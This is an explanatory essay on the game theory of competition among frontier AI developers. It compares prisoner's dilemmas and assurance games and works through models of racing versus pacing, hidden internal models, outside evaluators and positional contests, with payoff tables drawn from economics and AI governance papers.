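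Slowing down is harder, for a reason Olson explained by comparing lobbies with cartels. A lobby for lower taxes welcomes new members, because they share the costs without reducing the others' benefits. Firms that restrict output to raise prices want as few rivals as possible, because one firm's extra sales come at another's expense. A firm that stays out of the cartel can expand until it has taken most of the benefit. Almost every firm therefore has to join, and each can hold out for better terms. The same companies can behave like a lobby on one issue and a cartel on another.

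AI developers might well cooperate on research, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety work to avoid a race to the bottom. An agreement to slow down would resemble a lobby in that everyone would benefit from the lower risk, and a cartel in that any developer that kept going could take the others' customers.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means letting AI capabilities advance only as fast as safety work. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. On Olson's theory, agreement about the goal would not be enough. A handful of developers is an intermediate group at best, and to cooperate, its members must be able to see what the others are doing. They may not be able to, since a company can train a powerful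 model without releasing it.

A more definite prediction requires further assumptions about the developers' payoffs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. With *N* developers, each takes into account only one *N*th of the danger that its own research adds, much as Olson's members consider only their own share of the benefit. The developers also compete for a commercial prize.

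| Racing companies | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The race runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan took the 75 percent from an illustrative scenario and adjusted the model so that three companies would spend 50 percent, so these figures are not forecasts. The increase in spending also depends on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given level of research is the same however many companies there are. If each company adds its own danger instead, more rivals would not necessarily make each company race harder, although the total risk still rises in the cases with up to five companies.

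Olson's prediction is more pessimistic when new firms can enter the market. He writes in his encyclopedia article that a few firms can collude when it is difficult or expensive for others to enter. If established developers slowed down, a newcomer could win customers from them. With little existing business, the newcomer would also have less to lose from an accident that discredited the industry.

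Open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to run and modify, are harder to classify. Their releases help outside safety researchers but also give far more people a chance to remove a model's safeguards. Preventing misuse may then depend on the care of a latent group, one too large for anyone to watch.

Gan finds the opposite effect in an ideal case where every company publishes all its capability research at once. No company can get ahead, and each company's work advances a frontier that all of them share, so each has a reason to consider all the danger it adds. The companies slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real open-weight releases are very different from this case, because a company can publish a finished model months after training it and keep its methods private. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals.

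### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

Each developer in Gan's model resembles a herder in Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone adds animals until the pasture is ruined. A commons differs from a public good because one person's use leaves less for others, but people overuse a commons for a similar reason that they contribute too little to a public good. Hardin saw two main solutions, private ownership and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

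Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes groups that manage shared resources through their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they can feed through the winter. The villagers enforce it themselves, and the official who fines offenders may keep half the money. Ostrom also studied failures, such as the fishery at Bodrum in Turkey, where new boats kept arriving. She identified eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share.

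AI developers partly meet some of these. In September 2026, according to Gan, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties or limit on speed.

| Ostrom's principle | Do frontier developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly: few companies can afford frontier training, but newcomers can enter |
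| Rules that fit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Not for speed, which the accord leaves free |
| A say for users in changing the rules | Partly: companies have one, but most people at risk don't |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Partly: the accord requires audits, but rivals can't easily see unreleased models |
| Penalties that start small and increase | No |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Not for disputes about speed |
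| Freedom from outside authorities to make their own rules | Partly: the White House backs the accord, but antitrust law restricts deals between competitors |
| Several layers of organization for large systems | Partly: companies and some governments have rules, but no world body sets the pace |

Ostrom didn't claim that a group must satisfy all eight principles to succeed. Still, the villagers of Törbel had advantages that the principles leave out. Overgrazing would mainly have hurt the villagers themselves, and they had centuries to correct their mistakes. Hardin and Ostrom largely agree about why an unregulated pasture deteriorates, but they disagree about who can prevent it. Ostrom's answer depends on details of the group that can't be inferred from the payoffs alone.

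### Ideology and incentives

The philosopher Joseph Heath offers a practical reason to prefer the older vocabulary. In the blog post *Hobbes's difficult idea*, he describes social critics who explain that some outcome is terrible and that everyone should stop causing it. When nobody stops, the critics decide that people must be victims of an ideology, and criticize that ideology. When people accept the criticism and still don't stop, the critics look for a deeper ideology. Heath's example is Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *The Collapse of Western Civilization*, which blames inaction on climate change largely on "market fundamentalism". He replies that people can fully understand the danger and still have too little individual reason to change.

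Two teachers' stories in the comments support him. One gave about 80 students a hypothetical prisoner's dilemma, and only two chose to defect. The other offered a similar class what the students believed was a real choice between adding 5 percent to their own grade and adding 1 percent to everyone's. Only three chose to help everyone, although every student would have gained far more if the whole class had done so. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that what people approve of is a poor guide to what they do when they have to give something up.

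Moloch could easily become another of Heath's deeper ideologies, a name for whatever is wrong with a society. Olson's terms direct attention to things one can check, such as the number of parties and each party's share of the benefit. But ideology may still matter to the remedy, because even when incentives explain why people pollute, their beliefs can explain why they vote against a tax that would stop them. One commenter points out that Canadian politicians have avoided a price on carbon partly because opponents would call it "job killing".

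Another commenter, Virginie, doubts that climate change is a collective action problem. In her invented figures, cutting emissions leaves a rich oil shareholder 100 units worse off and a Senegalese farmer only 20 units better off. Heath answers that unequal gains are not a problem, but concedes that there is an apparent problem if someone loses. He suggests that the parties would have agreed on a different outcome if the market had worked properly. With Virginie's figures they wouldn't have, because the farmer gains too little to compensate the shareholder. Other commenters dispute the figures, but a frontier developer that expects to win the race could be in a similar position to the shareholder, and might prefer racing to a pause that everyone observed.

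## Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game: which one AI developers are in

The AI race is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field.

Such requests don't show that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because developers would make the same requests in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the others cooperate and defecting is best if they don't. In both games, everyone prefers a general slowdown to a general race. But if a developer knew that all its rivals had slowed down, it would race ahead of them in a prisoner's dilemma and slow down too in an assurance game.

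### Two payoff tables

Suppose developers A and B each choose between racing (improving their models as fast as possible) and pacing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. If the payoffs match those of the two armed countries, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

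If customers avoid a reckless developer whenever a careful one is available, so that racing alone is worth 1 instead of 3, the developers are in an assurance game.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pacing. In both games, pacing is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 to A. In the dilemma, racing is worth 3*p*, which is always 1 more, so A gains by racing even if it fully believes B's promise to pace. In the assurance game, racing is worth only *p*, so A does better by pacing whenever *p* is above one half. If the developers talk and each comes to believe that the other will probably pace, both will pace, and neither can gain by going back on its word.

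Talk may not be very convincing, though. A developer that secretly planned to race would also promise to pace, because it would get 1 instead of 0 if the promise persuaded its rival to pace. Developers may therefore want evidence of each other's plans.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies, whose models were far weaker at the time. They argued that competition could make companies spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but customers, courts and regulators punish them for dangerous products. Askell and her coauthors thought these pressures were weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on other people.

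They list five things that make cooperation easier: more trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. In the assurance game above, the trust A needs falls from one half to one third if any one of these payoffs changes: mutual pacing is worth 3 instead of 2, pacing alone −0.5 instead of −1, racing alone 0 instead of 1, or mutual racing −0.5 instead of 0.

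In a prisoner's dilemma, more trust has no effect, and reducing the loss from pacing alone doesn't stop a developer from exploiting a rival that paces. Mutual pacing becomes stable only if racing alone is worth no more than pacing together. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but not the other way around.

### Repeated play

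Developers keep releasing new models and can respond to one another, whereas in a one-shot dilemma a developer that races alone never faces its rival again. Suppose that A and B play the dilemma every year, that each sees what the other did, and that a payoff counts half as much for each year it is delayed. Each might adopt a grim trigger, which means pacing until the other races and then racing forever. If both do this, each gets 2 + 1 + ½ + …, a total of 4. If one does this and the other races from the start, the racer gets 3 in the first year and nothing afterward, while its rival loses 1.

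| | B paces until A races | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces until B races** | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| **A always races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The yearly payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice between these two plans is an assurance game because 4 is more than 3. Askell and colleagues observe something similar and conclude that one-shot examples probably make races to the bottom look harder to solve than they are.

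The threat works only if the rival is likely to notice the racing. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, derives an exact condition for cases without false alarms. Let *G* be the immediate gain from racing alone, *v* the yearly benefit of mutual pacing over mutual racing, *δ* the weight on next year's payoff, and *ψ* the probability that the rival detects the racing. The threat keeps both developers pacing if

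(1 − *δ*)*G* ≤ *δψv*.

In the example, *G* is 1, *v* is 2 and *δ* is one half, so each developer needs at least an even chance of catching the other.

The threat also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both developers race in it. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI race could well have a last round, since the first company to build a sufficiently capable system might leave the others permanently behind.

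*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries that ends with a single breakthrough, whose date nobody knows in advance. If the breakthrough is unlikely in any given round, the countries can sustain cooperation as long as they earn more in the meantime by both holding back than by both racing. A developer that expects to win within the year has much less reason to fear retaliation the year after. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a one-shot game.

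### How much danger it takes

Dasdan argues that AI development is plausibly a dilemma, and compares it with the failure of working hours to fall to the fifteen a week that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930. *The Tragedy of Productivity* uses five conditions to diagnose such cases:

1. Several actors decide independently.
2. Each either holds back or presses ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
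3. Pressing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if all pressed ahead.
5. Obstacles such as secrecy or the lack of a higher authority make agreements hard to enforce.

In earlier versions of the paper, the main theorem included the claim that the bad outcome persists, but Dasdan now offers this only as a hypothesis.

Dasdan's argument that AI meets these conditions has a weak point. Dasdan argues that racing pays even when rivals hold back, because a developer might capture an entire market, and that even a likely winner would prefer general restraint, because the danger of losing control of AI could outweigh a winner-take-all prize. But if the danger is that great, a developer racing alone would also do better to hold back, which makes this an assurance game. Dasdan acknowledges this possibility and doesn't claim to have ruled it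 out.

The model by Abraham and colleagues makes the boundary between the two games explicit. The country that makes the breakthrough gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Any acceleration, by one country or both, costs each of them *c* in added danger. Accelerating alone pays if

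(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2 and *x* is one quarter, the left side equals 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the danger lowers each one's payoff by less than 2, and in an assurance game if it lowers it by more.

| Cost of the danger | Both hold back | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
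| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Assurance game |

The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* expresses the boundary between the two games as a probability of disaster. In its model, whoever builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) gains *W* if it stays under control, and everyone loses *D* if it doesn't. Building it alone beats a mutual pause only if the probability of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 10 percent. A commenter objects that someone who would otherwise die of old age might value winning enormously, which would raise the boundary. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the boundary would be 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman also favor the assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025).

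In both of these calculations, a second racer adds no danger to what the first has already created. Once one side races, the other therefore has no safety reason to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption by letting a careful state win safely against a reckless one. They put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if the winner raced. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, and where the loser gets nothing, their formulas give these boundaries:

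| Harm from losing control, relative to the gain from winning safely | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both race or both pause |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause |

Unequal states may be in neither game. Suppose one state has an 88 percent chance of winning when both behave alike, and losing control would be three times as bad as winning is good. The leader then does best by pausing, whatever the other state does, while the laggard does best by racing, since it would otherwise have little chance of winning. A pausing state in this model can still reach superintelligence first, so pausing here is closer to careful development than to a halt.

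### A race against a safety threshold

In these models each side picks one of two actions. Real developers can choose any speed and change it later, and the danger depends on how far AI capabilities have outrun safety work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, includes these features of the real situation.

Two companies each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a company's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster until the more capable company passes the threshold. Both companies then face a risk that may increase with how far above the threshold that company is. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Even if both companies stop, the risk remains until the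 threshold reaches the more capable company's level.

Before any disaster, a company's profits grow at a rate of *a* times its own speed minus *b* times its rival's, where *a* is larger than *b*. The companies discount future profits at a rate *r*. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as the effective hazard *h*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the companies as it is under the actual, changing risk.

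Suppose that the companies start level at the threshold. If both pace at speed *g*, their profits grow at a rate of *g*(*a* − *b*) and they run no risk. If both race, profits grow faster, at *a* − *b*, but a disaster may end them. Per unit of current profit, the two futures are worth

both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

both race: 1 / (*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*).

Pacing together is worth more than racing together if *h* is greater than (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the extra growth both companies give up by pacing. Below this cutoff they can't keep pacing forever, because either can secure at least the value of joint racing by racing on its own.

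The cutoff for slowing down alone is higher. Suppose a company at the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. By slowing to speed *g*, the leader keeps both companies out of danger until the rival catches up. But the leader gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*a*, and the rival's progress keeps reducing the leader's profits at the same rate as before. The leader therefore benefits from slowing down alone only if *h* is greater than (1 − *g*)*a*.

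In one of the paper's examples, *a* is 2, *b* is 1, *r* is 3, *g* is one half and the effective hazard is 0.9.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

A hazard of 0.9 falls in the middle region. Pacing together is worth 0.400 and racing together 0.345. If a company with a lead of 0.10 slows down and its rival never does, the leader gets 0.340, so it prefers to race. If the rival would start pacing once it caught up, slowing down would be worth about 0.370 to the leader. The leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in any assurance game.

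In the region where only racing is an equilibrium, racing together is worth more to the companies than pacing together, so they would race even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down. Although the region looks like a prisoner's dilemma from outside, it is not one, and the companies are not in a multipolar trap. Everyone else may still be in great danger, because the companies in this model count a disaster only as lost profit. That is an ordinary externality, and an agreement between the companies would do nothing about it.

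Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the companies give up less growth to stay at the threshold. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, only pacing, of the two plans, would then be an equilibrium.

### Hidden models

The companies in this model can avoid a prisoner's dilemma because each sees the other's progress immediately. If each instead had to commit permanently to racing or pacing at the start, without seeing the other's choice, a company would face the payoffs below. These assume a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, with the other numbers unchanged.

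| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **Company races** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

Racing is now better in both columns, although both companies would prefer to pace together. With the same technology, danger and profits, the companies are in an assurance game when they can observe and respond to each other and a prisoner's dilemma when they can't.

Real AI companies are somewhere between these extremes, since a company's internal models may be well ahead of those it has released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between when a company develops a new capability and when it deploys it. Rivals learn of the capability only at deployment, so a company that starts racing in secret can build a lead during the lag. Its rival will race too once it finds out, but by then it can't close the gap.

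| Lag before rivals find out | Value of racing in secret | Value of continuing to pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

With these numbers, the companies can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time, which is how long their profits would take to grow by about 84 percent if both raced. The length of the lag matters only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the companies won't pace however quickly they learn of each other's progress, and if it is above the upper one, they can sustain pacing at any lag.

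A shorter lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both companies racing is still an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, could work inside each company and report on the company's progress before release. The evaluator would need no power to punish, since the rival's response would be the punishment. However, in their model a hidden system is harmless until its release, whereas a company could lose control of a system that it uses only internally.

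*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, considers companies that can't restart once they stop. When the danger is high relative to profits, each wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each may keep going, hoping the other will stop first.

### More developers and different beliefs

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two companies, and trust is harder to establish among more. In the simple assurance game, A paces if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to pace. Suppose that there are five developers, that each thinks every other has an independent 80 percent chance of pacing, and that a single racer spoils the outcome for the rest. Each developer then puts the chance that all four rivals pace at only 41 percent, below the 50 percent threshold, so all five race.

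In the model, the safety threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the companies do. In practice, developers carry out much of the safety research themselves. A developer that moves staff from safety to capabilities in order to race would slow the threshold's rise while moving away from it faster. But more capable AI might speed up safety research, in which case slowing down would delay that research, a drawback the model leaves out.

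Real developers also disagree about the danger, unlike the two companies in the game. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero".

Suppose that in the worked example one company believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. For the optimistic company, racing together is worth 0.417 and pacing together 0.400, so it races whatever its rival does. The cautious company would much rather both paced, but its best response to a rival that always races is to race too. Its promises to slow down won't change the optimist's mind, because the optimist isn't racing out of fear of being left behind. New evidence about the danger might change it. The first strategy that Askell and colleagues proposed in 2019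 was to correct mistaken beliefs of this kind.

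## Competition for rank and winner-take-all races

A developer that fears being left behind cares how its models compare with its rivals' as well as how good they are. Unlike most things companies compete for, rank is in fixed supply, so when one company moves up to first place, another moves down. Economists have studied this kind of competition since the 1970s, mostly in relation to houses, jobs and patents.

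### Positional goods

A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on rank relative to others. Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. The two definitions overlap because rank usually decides who gets goods in fixed supply. If there are three attractive jobs, they go to the three best-qualified applicants, however good the rest are.

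Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want such a good. It may become crowded, which is an ordinary externality. For example, families move to a suburb to be near open country, and a newer suburb then cuts them off from it. Buyers may also bid up the price, as they do for leisure land, and much of what they lose then goes to the sellers. Or competitors may have to meet more requirements to get the good. When more people have degrees, employers ask for degrees in jobs that once required only a high school diploma, and applicants spend extra years studying for the same jobs. Hirsch thought bidding could also become wasteful if people work longer hours to keep up with one another's bids.

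The blog post *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) objects that this definition is far too broad and that Hirsch never shows why the shortage of vacation homes in the Hamptons is a problem to solve rather than a fact of life. That seems right about the shortage, but the extra years of study are different, since the same people could have had the same jobs without them. How much of that time is wasted depends on whether the applicants also learn something useful.

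### Rat races and Frank's tax

People may compete for rank even if they don't care about it for its own sake. In George Akerlof's rat race (1976), employers can't observe how able each worker is, so able workers show it by working on a faster assembly line than they would like. Suppose that at a comfortable speed an able worker produces $100 of goods a day and a less able one $60. If there are equal numbers of each and employers can't tell them apart, everyone earns $80. On a faster line, an able worker produces $110, but the strain is as bad as losing $15, so she ends up with the equivalent of $95. For a less able worker, the strain would be as bad as losing $55, so she does better to stay on the slow line for $60.

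If employers could observe ability, the able workers would earn $100 at a comfortable speed, so the race costs each of them $5. But they prefer the race to the $80 they would get if a law slowed every line down. The problem comes from hidden information, as it did in Greenwald and Stiglitz's labor market.

Robert Frank uses the term "positional externality" for the harm people do to others' relative standing when they improve their own. In one of his thought experiments, most people choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation while others have six than two weeks while others have one. If rank matters more for houses than for free time, people will work too much to buy bigger houses, and when everyone does so, nobody's house is bigger relative to the others. This can happen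 even when no information is hidden.

To remedy this, Frank proposes a progressive tax on consumption. Each household would pay tax on its income minus its savings, at rates that rise with its spending. If rich families all responded by building smaller additions to their mansions, the mansions would still rank about the same in size, and the families would lose little that they value.

Todd Kashdan and Daniel Klein replied in 2006 that striving for rank has benefits, and that people can choose among many ladders. A surgeon who wants to be the best in the city may save more patients, and someone with a small house may be the best singer in a choir. The second point is weaker when rank on one ladder determines rank on the others. Some AI developers believe that the first company to build a sufficiently capable system will dominate every other market too. The first point matters more for AI,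 because companies that compete to build the best model also produce something people use.

### Contests and patent races

Gordon Tullock's model of a contest (1980) shows how much rivals will spend on a prize of fixed size. *Racing to Ruin* uses the same kind of contest to divide profits between two AI companies. Let *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. If rival *i* spends *x*ᵢ and all of them together spend *X*, then *i* wins with probability *x*ᵢ/*X* and has an expected gain of

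*Vx*ᵢ/*X* − *x*ᵢ.

Another dollar of spending is worthwhile as long as it adds more than a dollar to *i*'s expected winnings. The rival therefore stops where

*V*(*X* − *x*ᵢ)/*X*² = 1.

If the rivals are identical, *X* equals *nx*. Each then spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², and together they spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. For a prize of 100:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
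| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Five rivals each spend 16, or 80 in total, competing for a prize of 100. If they all halved their spending to 8, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and their average gain would rise from 4 to 12. But a rival who expected the others to spend 8 each would do best to spend about 25, for an expected gain of about 19.

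Money spent on a contest is wasted if it only affects who wins, as when companies lobby for the same license. Spending on research also makes a discovery more likely. Glenn Loury (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) modeled patent races in which firms spend money to make a discovery sooner, and found that rivals may duplicate one another's work and spend too much in total. Whether they spend too much depends on how much of a discovery's value the winner can keep.

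If a laboratory can spend 30 for an even chance of discovering a drug, and the patent is worth 100, the first laboratory enters. If several succeed, each is equally likely to get the patent. A second laboratory therefore has a 37.5 percent chance of getting it, which is worth more than the 30 it spends, so it enters too. But it raises the chance that anyone discovers the drug only from 50 to 75 percent, which adds 25 in expected patent value at a cost of 30. A third would have only a 29.2 percent chance of getting the patent, so it stays out. Two laboratories are too many unless patients gain enough from the drug beyond the price they pay.

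| Patients' gain beyond the price | Laboratories worth having | Laboratories that enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 3 | 2 |

With gains to patients of 200, the third laboratory would add 37.5 in expected value for a cost of 30, but it can't collect enough of that value to justify entering. Harm to outsiders works in the opposite direction. If each laboratory's experiments imposed an expected harm of 10 on its neighbors, the second laboratory would no longer be worth having in the middle case. Whether companies are doing too much AI research depends on how the benefits to users compare with the dangers to everyone, which the intensity of the competition doesn't show.

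### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was probably the first formal model of an AI race to include such a danger. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

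A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, measures how positional the prize is. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams increases.

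The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when the teams know least about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, how carefully the leader acts depends on the size of its lead, and two teams that are almost level take almost no precautions.

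There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if capability matters little and enmity is low. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can also reduce the danger, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

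### Knowing where rivals stand

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores of *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 99 percent if *m* is 50.

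Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is harmful. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete, while states that learn they are close compete harder. The second effect outweighs the first only when leads are very decisive. In the paper's main example, public knowledge becomes the riskier kind of knowledge when *m* reaches about 6.

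Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model but test it only weakly, because they mostly show how fast the rivals built missiles and satellites, not how much safety they gave up.

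This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that AI companies can sustain pacing more easily if they see each other's progress. But companies in their model can respond to what they see, whereas in Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models each side chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the other's choice. Regular reports on rivals' progress are therefore more likely to help early in a long race than just before the finish.

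Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) give some idea of how people behave when they can see their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they paired 338 participants for races of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

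In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose it if both had just played safe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the AI models are about disasters that hurt everyone.

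### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines what happens when a disaster would hurt the winner and the loser equally. Two players can each deploy a general AI worth *V*. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe, in which case the follower gets a share *S* of its value and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise, each suffers damage *D*. Their expected payoffs are

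leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above the preemption threshold,

*V*ₚ = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if *V* is above the survival threshold,

*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*).

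Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, a player would rather deploy than let its rival deploy, even though it expects to lose by deploying. If the cost is 10, the damage is 100, the chance of safety is 0.8 and the follower gets 10 percent of the prize, the region runs from about 15.6 to 41.7.

Doubling the damage to 200 leaves the lower threshold unchanged and raises the upper one to 69.4. Tan concludes that a larger potential catastrophe widens the region in which players race at a loss and doesn't deter the race. For the same reason, Tan expects little effect from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously, unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

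This conclusion depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. Tan makes this assumption deliberately, to describe a race already under way. But if neither player deploys, both get zero. The table below adds that possibility and gives each player an even chance of being first when both try to deploy.

| Value of the AI | Deploy, rival waits | Wait, rival deploys | Both try to deploy | Game |
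|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −22.8 | −19.2 | −21 | Both wait |
| 30 | −8.4 | −17.6 | −13 | Assurance game |
| 50 | 6 | −16 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70 | 20.4 | −14.4 | 3 | Both deploy, and both gain |

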